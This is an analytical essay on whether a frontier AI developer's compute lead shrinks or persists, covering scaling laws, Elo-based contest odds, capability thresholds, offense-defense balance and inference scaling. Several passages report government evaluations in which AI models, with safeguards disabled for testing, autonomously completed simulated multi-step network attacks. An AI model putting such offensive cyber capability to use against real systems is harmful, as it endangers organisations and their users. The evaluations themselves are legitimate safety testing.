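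A constant ratio of compute also moves the boundary between converging and non-converging measures to log C. The gap stays constant on a measure that grows as log C and shrinks to zero on measures that grow more slowly, such as log log C.

A constant lead can look like a shrinking one when it is measured in percentage points. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and found that ten times the training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In case C, this gives the leader an advantage of 0.85 in log-odds, whatever the rival's score. The leader scores 70% when the rival scores 50%, 95.5% when the rival scores 90%, and 99.6% when the rival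 scores 99%. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to less than 1, even though the rival has not closed any of the distance in compute or log-odds.

### How well the assumptions hold

The small developer in the original model improves only because it gets better chips and algorithms for free. If the large developer keeps its best methods to itself, the small one improves more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues point out that bounded measures still converge as long as some progress reaches everyone, but convergence could take a long time. If the small developer gained only from cheaper chips, its reducible loss would fall by just 5% a year and take 13 years to halve.

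Mertens and colleagues provide the best evidence that much progress is shared. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress common to all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or roughly a factor of 3 a year, close to the 2.8 in the model. They also found that some developers had a "secret sauce" that made them up to 61 times as efficient as the small developers used for comparison, but this mattered mainly for smaller models. At the frontier, 80% to 90% of performance came from compute, which had grown about 5,000-fold. They relied on outside estimates of training compute for closed models, though the main result held without those models. They left out reasoning models, where secret methods may matter more.

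Even public techniques may give a larger benefit to developers with more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they tested in small models explained less than a factor of 10, and others from the literature explained less than another factor of 10. Most of the gain they could explain came from two changes that help more as compute grows: the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer used in today's language models, and the better balance between model size and amount of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way,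 since their largest model had 29 million parameters.

A developer stuck at $1,000 would gain less from such techniques than it does in the model. If its algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year while the large developer's improved by 2.8, the loss gap would peak at 0.37 after 4.3 years, instead of at 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years the gap would still be 0.26, above the original model's peak.

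New techniques also take time to spread. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. This learning closes about 11% of the capability gap each month. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it has less to learn as it gets closer. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why a follower may close most of a gap quickly and the rest slowly.

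The rate of algorithmic progress could change if AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether progress would then accelerate even with a fixed amount of compute, and it did in 49% of runs. The largest source of uncertainty was the current rate of efficiency improvement, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. If the leader kept these gains secret, they would raise its own growth rate rather than the shared one, so its lead could widen for much longer.

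For their losses to converge, both developers must also learn from the same kind of text and have the same floor, which is the lowest loss they could reach with unlimited text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) partly supports the assumption of a shared floor. Its estimates for three training recipes are close together, between 1.89 and 1.96. But the fits are noisy, and the difference of 0.07 is more than four times the loss gap in case A. If that difference were real, a developer with the better recipe would keep a lead however much progress the two shared.

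A more serious problem is that developers no longer train only on human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are uncertain whether their model applies when AI systems learn from reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves. Models become more alike as they master the rarer skills in human text, which contains a limited set, but models that can practise new skills have no such common endpoint. Ivanov attributes about half of open models' recent progress to sources other than pretraining, so the cases where leads may not shrink could be as important as those where they do.

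The third assumption, that investment keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, can't hold for long. After twenty years the large developer would be spending $114 trillion on a model, about what the world economy produces in a year. The industry's total spending is already growing much more slowly. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that capital spending by nine large cloud companies will rise 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. S&P Global Ratings expects six big spenders to have negative free operating cash flow in both years and to recover only by 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). Josh You pointed out that a single developer can outgrow the industry only for a while.

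The leader's advantage is smaller if its spending grows more slowly. If the large developer's spending grew by 60% a year, the loss gap would peak after about four years at 0.09 instead of 0.20. If its spending stopped growing, the compute ratio would become constant and the loss gap would shrink from then on. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that their classification doesn't depend on exponential growth. The same measures are meek if each side's compute grows only as a power of time, although convergence then takes longer.

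### Convergence that comes too late

A theorem about the long run doesn't specify when a lead will shrink. In the original model, the loss gap after ten years is 0.09, still slightly wider than the starting gap between leader and rival in case C. For specific tasks, the date depends on how hard the task is. The table applies the time-horizon formula from Fogelson and colleagues to tasks of different lengths. They plotted the first three lengths, and the last row extends the formula to a working week.

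| Task length | When the gap peaks | Frontier model's success rate | Fixed-budget model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | start of 2025 | 90% | 80% |
| 1 hour | autumn 2026 | 84% | 50% |
| 4 hours | start of 2028 | 85% | 38% |
| 40 hours | spring 2030 | 89% | 23% |

The best models have improved faster than the formula predicts. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 719 minutes, which the formula doesn't reach until spring 2027, so the real peaks would probably come earlier. The gap would still peak later, and be wider at its peak, on longer tasks. By the time the small developer has nearly caught up on four-hour tasks, the frontier developer is far ahead on week-long ones. The gap therefore closes on each task in turn, but never for someone who always wants the hardest work that AI can do.

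A temporary lead can also leave lasting advantages. Pilz and colleagues note that a developer that reaches a capability first may use its early profits to grow and cut costs, or build its models into products that customers find hard to leave. It could then keep its market after its models are no longer noticeably better.

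## Contests and thresholds, where a small edge can decide the outcome

In contests and at thresholds, a small difference in ability can make a large difference to the outcome. When only the best model wins, the better of two models can keep winning even as they become almost equally good. A slightly better model can also finish a task at which its rival always fails. A shrinking gap in loss may therefore do little to help whoever is behind.

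### Ratings and playing strength

Board games give the cleanest measurements of how compute affects contests, because researchers can make two programs play each other thousands of times and count the wins. They usually summarise the results as Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the formula for the expected score of player i against player j, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

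expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Players with equal ratings expect to score 50%, and a player rated 400 points higher expects 91%.

An Elo rating is a logarithm of the Bradley–Terry strength already described for chess programs: r = 400 × log₁₀(strength). Adding 400 points therefore means multiplying strength by ten. Now suppose that a program's rating rises by c points whenever its training compute grows tenfold. Each tenfold increase then multiplies its strength by the same factor, 10^(c/400), so strength is a power of compute:

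strength ∝ C^a, with a = c/400

A leader with k times its rival's compute has k^a times its rival's strength. Its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two, which gives

chance of winning = k^a / (1 + k^a)

This formula depends only on the ratio k, so if both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the leader's chance of winning stays the same, even though the gap in loss between them shrinks every year.

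### Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the exponent for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect their two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method that learns entirely through self-play. Jones saved copies at different points in training to get 2,800 players, which played about 700 million matches. To fix the top of the scale, Jones matched the best players against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

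At first a program plays no better than chance. Its rating then rises by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, and levels off at perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that the slope was the same on every board size, so a developer could work out in advance how much compute a given rating would take. Jones saw no sudden jumps that might have meant a program had discovered a key insight.

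Jones sums up the slope by saying that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. That is slightly too low for Jones's own Hex results. A two-thirds win rate corresponds to an exponent of 1, but Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from those results, which would give a win rate of 71%.

Neumann and Gros ran a similar experiment on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They rated 1,326 programs on the first game and 714 on the second, and repeated each training run six times with different random starting points. Ratings again rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, but less steeply than in Hex. The exponent was 0.55 for both games, so a program with twice its opponent's compute would win about 59% of the time. They don't know why Hex gave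 a higher figure. The cause may be a difference between the games, or it may be that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros only made them wider.

They also found that a network's prediction error on positions solved by a perfect program was a poor guide to how its playing strength would scale. In these games, at least, one couldn't have determined the winner from prediction error without playing the matches.

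In all three games, the advantage of extra compute disappears near perfect play. The straight line in Connect Four broke when programs came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, which corresponds to an expected score of 49% against it. Harder games take much more compute to reach that level. Each extra row and column in Hex raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold, so the largest board needed roughly 120,000 times as much as the smallest.

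### When a share of compute is a chance of winning

With an exponent of 1, the formula becomes k/(1 + k), so the leader's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined compute. A leader with 60 units against a rival with 40 wins 60% of the time. Share is therefore the right measure here, unlike in the scaling laws for loss.

Jones describes a toy game, suggested by Paul Christiano, in which a player's chance of winning equals its share of the compute. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins. With 60 draws against 40, each of the hundred numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins 60% of the time. Jones speculated that Hex might work in a similar way, with each program searching a pool of strategies as large as its compute and the program that finds the better strategy winning.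 But Jones treated the match between Hex and the toy game as a coincidence pending checks on other games, and the exponent of 0.55 in Connect Four and Pentago doesn't fit the toy game.

The toy game also works with more than two players. If everyone competes at once for one prize, each player's chance of winning is its share of all the draws. For other exponents, the natural way to calculate the leader's chance is to divide its strength by the sum of everyone's strengths. The table uses the three exponents for contests against one rival and against all rivals at once.

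| Case | One rival, a = 0.55 | One rival, a = 1 | One rival, a = 1.3 | All rivals, a = 0.55 | All rivals, a = 1 | All rivals, a = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 60% | 63% | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| B | 65% | 75% | 81% | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| C | 80% | 92% | 96% | 33% | 60% | 76% |

Against a single rival, the leader always does best in case C, where eight small rivals split the other 40% of the compute. When everyone competes for the same prize, the effect of that split depends on the exponent. It makes no difference at exactly 1 and weakens the rivals above 1. Below 1, it helps them, because compute matters less and each rival has a separate chance to win. With an exponent of 0.55, the leader in case C has 60% of the compute but loses two times out of three.

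None of these exponents makes a bare majority decisive. A leader with 51% of the compute against a rival's 49% wins 51% of the time at an exponent of 1 or 1.3. Raising that to 90% would take an exponent of about 55.

A long series of games favors the leader more than a single game does. If a leader wins each game with probability 60% and the games are independent, it wins a best-of-11 series 75% of the time and a best-of-101 series 98% of the time. A firm competing for hundreds of similar customers is in something like the longer series if it has to win a majority of them. But a leader with a 51% chance in each game would need a series of about 4,100 games to have a 90% chance of winning it. Real games are also seldom independent, since a loser can study its defeats, and a weakness that loses one game may lose the next.

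### Contest success functions and prizes for the best

Economists use similar formulas, called contest success functions, to relate what each side spends on lobbying, a lawsuit or a war to its chance of success. The formula associated with Gordon Tullock is the one above, with spending in place of compute. Jack Hirshleifer also studied a version in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio.

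The choice between the two formulas matters when everyone's compute is growing. Suppose 60 units of compute against 40 gives a 60% chance of winning under both formulas, and both sides' compute then grows tenfold, to 600 and 400. Under Tullock's formula the chance is still 60%, because the ratio is unchanged. Under Hirshleifer's it rises to 98%, because the difference has grown from 20 units to 200. The board game results support the ratio formula, at least until play is nearly perfect, since equal multiples of compute added equal numbers of rating points.

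A contest success function gives the chance of winning, but the size of the prize depends on the rules. In a winner-takes-all contest, a close second gets nothing. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract awarded to the model that scores best on some measure. Even if all models are converging on a ceiling, the one with the most compute stays slightly ahead and could win every time. Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers will catch up in loss, but they accept this as an exception and compare it to a running race, where a tiny difference in speed decides the winner. They add that training a model to beat an opponent rewards finding situations unfamiliar to the opponent, so average loss on ordinary text may not predict the result well.

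The better model's chance of winning also depends on how noisy the measurement is. In case A the leader is about 1.8 points ahead on the ECI. If a buyer's test measures each model with a random error of 2 points (one standard deviation), the leader wins the contract about 74% of the time. Cutting the error to half a point raises that to more than 99%. A more accurate test therefore makes the same small lead more decisive, which works against a buyer who wants to keep several suppliers in business.

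### Tasks that are possible or impossible

An imperfect translation can still be useful, but some work is useless unless it is complete, such as a proof, which fails if one step is false.

A recent example comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests whether AI models can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish and take over a simulated company network, called a cyber range. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the institute, the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on the institute's hardest range, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

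The range was a serious test in some respects. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range's design had gone through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. The models had no human help, but the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute. These results are good evidence of a large change between models, but weaker evidence of what would happen to a real company with people defending it.

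They also don't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol had no chance. At 95% confidence, twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 22%. Even to go from 22% to 78%, errors per step would have to fall about sixfold, by the formula for tasks with many steps. That takes over 100,000 times the compute at the average exponent of 0.155, and about seven times at the exponent of 0.9 from GPT-3's additions. OpenAI released these models within about five months of one another, so either the errors that matter here fall much faster with compute than average, or something other than pretraining compute caused the improvement.

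Tests that give partial credit make the same change look more gradual. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of security challenges.

| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

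On most of these, GPT-6 Astra succeeds two to four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes it a good deal better on the tests in this table, while on the cyber range it can do something its predecessor can't. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels may not match how difficult the challenges are for models.

On an easier range, an average improvement of six steps was enough to take the best result from an unfinished attack to a finished one. The AI Security Institute's earlier tests used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

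### An advantage that ends when rivals cross

A threshold helps the leader only while the leader has crossed it and its rivals have not. Suppose an ability requires effective compute C*, a rival has C, and the leader has k × C. The leader alone has the ability as long as C* lies between C and k × C. That window is log₂ k doublings wide, or 0.6 doublings in case A, 1.6 in case B and 3.6 in case C.

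If each doubling of effective compute brings one new ability, the leader's lead in doublings is also the average number of abilities it has that a given rival lacks. In case C, the leader usually has three or four such abilities. As both sides grow, the rival gains the oldest of these while the leader gains a new one, so the list keeps changing but doesn't get longer. In case A, the leader has one such ability a little over half the time and none otherwise. Later training can shift either side's threshold for an ability, so the actual order in which the two sides cross thresholds would be less regular.

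Once every rival has crossed the threshold, the ability gives no advantage by itself. This has partly happened with The Last Ones, one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete it, after Mythos Preview. The institute took this as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. A commentary on Mythos from RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly predicts that the capability will spread, and mentions OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a system from China's 360 Digital Security Group. How long a leader remains the only one past the threshold depends on how fast its rivals' effective compute grows.

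Being first can still bring a lasting benefit when a prize can be won only once. Whoever first proves a famous conjecture gets the credit, and a rival that could have proved it six months later gets none. This combines a threshold with a winner-takes-all contest, so the leader keeps the prize even after rivals gain the same ability.

For some dangerous abilities, though, it hardly matters which developer crosses the threshold first. Fogelson and colleagues discuss harms that mostly arrive once a model passes a fixed level, such as reliably guiding a novice through key steps towards a weapon. If progress in chips and algorithms eventually brings small developers to that level, a leader's good behaviour only delays the danger. They add that other kinds of misuse have no such fixed level. An attacker may care about how many targets it can reach, how fast it moves and whether it can adapt to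 defenders, and having more compute than the defender could still matter for all of these after both have passed a given level of ability.

### Attack and defence as both sides invest more

If a network's owner has used an AI model to repair it, whether a similar model can still break in depends on the balance between offence and defence, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies how this balance changes when both sides invest more, even if the ratio between their investments stays fixed.

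Their model of software security assumes that a system contains N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, independently and at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker is left with the flaws that only it has found:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

A and D can't exceed N. The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws, assuming that each side finds flaws in proportion to its compute until it has found them all. In the last two columns, the attacker has the leader's advantage from case A and case C, respectively.

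| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws, equal attacker | Attacker with 1.5 times the compute | Attacker with 12 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 13.5 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides invest little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can exploit almost every flaw it finds. As both invest more, the attacker benefits until each side has found half the flaws. After that, further investment helps the defender, because the defender has missed few flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

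The value of a compute lead changes in the same way. With little investment, twelve times the compute gives the attacker ten times as many usable flaws as an attacker with compute equal to the defender's would have. When the defender has found 90 of the 100 flaws, the same lead gives the attacker only one more. This favours the defender only if it finds very nearly all the flaws. If both sides find 99, an equal attacker still expects to have about one usable flaw, which may be enough.

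Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The attacker can concentrate its troops anywhere along a front, while the defender has to spread its troops along all of it. In their example, the front has ten points, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and at most one unit from each side can fight at each point. If each side has one unit in total, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point and 0.8 of the attacker's unit gets through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five each, none get through, because the defender has half a unit at every point. Even an attacker with twelve times as many troops wouldn't get through, since it still couldn't fit more than one unit at any point.

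Missiles are probably an exception. If every interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping the missile it aims at, then on average one missile gets through when 10 face 10 interceptors, and 100 get through when 1,000 face 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the sky with enough interceptors to reverse this, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think swarms of defensive drones might manage it, since drones can hover and coordinate.

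It isn't clear where software security now lies on this curve. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their basic model that nobody adds new flaws, so a company that writes code faster than it can check it may never reach the part of the curve that favours defenders. They also note that if automated tools lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, the defender benefits, because it repairs the flaws that both know about. This would help defenders wherever everyone uses similar AI models, and it gives a leader with a very different model a reason not to share it.

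Different organisations may also be at different points on the curve. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. It responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, detect intrusions and automate the response. A bank that does all this might make a rival's extra compute nearly useless against it, while a small hospital with old software remains an easy target for anyone past the threshold.

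A shift from strong offence to strong defence could make states worse off before it makes them better off. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small force is enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires a lot of weapons. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be short and less destructive.

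People disagree about whether such shifts have happened before. Some infer from long-run figures for deaths in conflict that the balance has stayed fairly stable despite huge changes in technology. *Thoughts on the offense defense balance rarely changes* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance, and that the logarithmic scale of the usual graph hides large swings. It accepts, though, that the lack of a long-run trend is interesting. The objection about deaths seems right, because if attacking became easier but states also became more cautious, deaths might not change.

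### Where board games stop being a guide

The formula for Hex is not a reliable way to estimate a country's chance of getting its way from its share of compute. The exponents come from very small programs. Jones's largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, around 200 million times less than GPT-4, and the exponent varied by more than a factor of two even among three simple games.

AlphaZero also had unusually good feedback. It could play as many games as its compute allowed, under fixed rules and with clear results. Nobody can practise a trade war or a succession crisis millions of times, and what worked in one may fail in the next. Compute probably adds less strength where feedback is this poor. But the flattening near perfect play may never arrive in politics, because nobody knows what perfect play would be there or how far today's players are from it.

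In the games, both sides had the same position and differed only in compute. In case A, with an exponent of 0.55, the leader's extra compute makes it only 25% stronger, so a rival that is 25% stronger for any other reason, such as better intelligence or a loyal population, would match it. RUSI's commentary makes a similar prediction about cyber conflict. If attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage depends on what people can still add, including niche skills and insiders.

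Jones points out that Elo also has a weakness. It relies on the assumption that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, so the ratings don't help predict who will win. Political strengths may well be circular in the same way, with one state able to win a naval war, another a propaganda campaign and a third a contest over supplies.

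Unlike Hex players, governments and companies can negotiate a split, bring in allies, or refuse to compete, for example when even the winner would end up worse off. Alliances alone can change the odds a great deal. At an exponent of 1, the leader in case C beats any one of its eight rivals 92% of the time, but only 60% of the time if all eight pool their compute against it.

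## What else the compute can buy: more copies, longer reasoning and faster research

In most of the calculations so far, the leader uses its extra compute for one larger training run. A developer can also use it to run more copies of a model, to let each copy reason for longer, or to search for better algorithms. The returns on these uses differ a lot from those on training, and the returns on running more copies aren't logarithmic.

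### More copies

If two developers have equally good models and one has three times the inference compute, it can run three times as many copies at the same speed. The leader can therefore run 1.5 times as many copies as its rival in case A, 3 times in case B and 12 times in case C. These returns are linear as long as there is enough work and the copies can divide it among themselves.

Developers already use teams of agents this way. The newsletter Ninzaverse reports that five researchers used 80 AI agents to mathematically verify the messaging app Signal in four weeks. If every agent worked the whole time, that is 320 agent-weeks of work. Agents can divide up verification because it involves proving many separate statements about a program. If a rival had the compute to run 80 agents, the leader could run 120 in case A and 960 in case C.

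Copies stop helping when the tasks run out, since a company with 1,000 bugs to fix has little use for a 1,001st copy. They also stop helping when some steps have to wait for others. Computer engineers describe this limit with Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest can't be divided at all, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

The table gives the leader's speed as a multiple of its rival's.

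| Case | Fully divisible job | A tenth indivisible, rival has 10 copies | A tenth indivisible, rival has 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 | 1.46 | 1.06 |
| C | 12 | 1.77 | 1.08 |

With 100 copies, the rival does the job more than nine times as fast as a single worker, and adding more copies could never make it more than ten times as fast. In case C, the leader has 1,200 copies but finishes only slightly sooner. It would do better to keep 100 copies on this job and use the other 1,100 to start eleven more.

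A leader usually has better models as well as more inference compute, and the two advantages multiply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the research work that AI does as inference compute multiplied by a quality factor. Estimates from 2023 imply that each ECI point raises this factor by 16% to 35%. At 3 ECI points per doubling of training compute, these estimates give the following advantages in total work.

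| Case | From more inference compute | From a better model | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 times | 1.3–1.7 times | 2.0–2.5 times |
| B | 3 times | 2.0–4.2 times | 6–12 times |
| C | 12 times | 5–25 times | 60–300 times |

On this measure, the leader's advantage is larger than its compute ratio, whereas the logarithm suggests it would be smaller. The row for case A is much more reliable than the row for case C, because Cunningham and colleagues warn that the exchange rate is out of date and combines two studies of different models and tasks. It also assumes that the work can be divided, so it doesn't apply to tasks such as proving a theorem that no single copy can prove.

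People who use the same model can also get different amounts out of it, depending on how much compute they have to run it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. A government that buys access to the best model may therefore get much less out of it than the company that built it.

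### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more inference compute on each question by writing out more reasoning before it answers. OpenAI published a chart of this effect in 2024, when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute.

Toby Ord made the same objection to this chart as to the pretraining charts, that the logarithmic axis hides how fast the cost rises. He read it as showing that going from about 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute per question, or 9 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the leader could gain about 5 points over its rival in case A, 14 in case B and 32 in case C. These gaps are large but apply only to the steep part of the curve. The developer also pays for the extra reasoning on every question, whereas it pays for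 training once.

Another way to spend more on a question is to let the model try it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 300 give 95%. A leader with k times the inference compute can make k times as many attempts, so its chance of failing them all is the rival's chance of failure raised to the power k.

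| Case | Leader's chance if the rival has 10% | Leader's chance if the rival has 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 65% |
| B | 27% | 88% |
| C | 72% | 99.98% |

On this kind of task, extra attempts can be a much better use of compute than extra training. At the average scaling exponent of 0.155, twelve times the pretraining compute would raise a 10% success rate to only about 21%.

Scores across a whole benchmark rise only with the logarithm of spending partly because problems differ hugely in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and the model's chance of solving them in one attempt ranges from nearly 1 down to 1 in 100,000, with 20 problems in each factor of ten. With n attempts at each problem, the model solves most of those whose chance is above 1/n. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds about 20 solved problems, so the score rises in a straight line when plotted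 against the logarithm of attempts. The leader's advantage on this benchmark would be about 4 points in case A and 22 in case C.

The gains from more attempts flatten once only problems the model never solves remain. They also flatten if the model repeats the same mistake, because the attempts are then no longer independent.

The need to recognise the right answer is a more common limit. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker wrongly accepts 1% of the failures. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are then correct, and more attempts don't raise that share. Repeated attempts work well for proofs and for programs with good tests, but a government choosing among 1,000 diplomatic strategies has no comparable test to identify the best one.

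### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining has had published scaling laws since 2020, but reinforcement learning got its first large public study only in 2025. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to test training methods, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They found that the pass rate on problems held back from training follows an S-curve:

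R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In a test, the formula was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

Suppose B is 1, an invented value, and the rival has just reached C_mid. The rival has then made 50% of the possible gain, while the leader has made 60% in case A, 75% in case B and 92% in case C. If the rival has made 90% of the gain, the leader is only 9 percentage points ahead even in case C.

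The ceiling depends on the method. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. A leader without this fix could never overtake a rival that had used it to train past 52%, however many chips the leader added. The researchers also found that some methods that do better with little compute do worse with a lot, so a developer that tests only at small scale can choose the wrong one.

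*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most training runs never get near the ceiling. Far below it, a simple logarithm fits about as well as the S-curve. Both formulas predicted results reliably up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliably in coding and planning. A rival in case A could therefore use its own runs to estimate how much the leader's extra compute would improve its results in mathematics, but a rival in case C would have to guess.

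Logarithmic returns are steeper for some uses of compute than for others. OpenAI's o1 charts plotted accuracy against both inference compute and the compute used for reinforcement learning, and Ord noticed that the reinforcement learning line rose about half as steeply. The gain that took 100 times as much inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times as much training compute.

Developers could increase reinforcement learning compute by such multiples at first because they started from so little. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, so DeepSeek could have multiplied it by about 27 before it matched pretraining. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that METR's time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027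 as reinforcement learning becomes a sizable part of total compute.

### How experiments become capability

Experiments take most of the compute that developers use for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Researchers try ideas on small models, test the promising ones on larger models and use the best in the next large training run. If this produces an algorithm that needs half the compute for the same performance, the developer's effective compute doubles without new chips, which adds about 3 ECI points.

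People disagree about what limits this process. If researchers are short of good ideas and time to write code, AI systems that can come up with ideas and write code could speed it up greatly. But if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, more labour, human or artificial, would help little.

Economists have a standard formula for such cases. Let L be research labour and E be compute for experiments, each as a multiple of today's level. If both matter equally today, the speed of research is

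(½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The table gives the speed of research when labour grows and compute for experiments stays fixed.

| How replaceable compute is | Ten times the labour | 100 times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Somewhat (ρ = −0.5) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Easily (ρ close to 0) | 3.2 | 10 | none |

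Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. One study used changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute to estimate it, but Cunningham and colleagues call its findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

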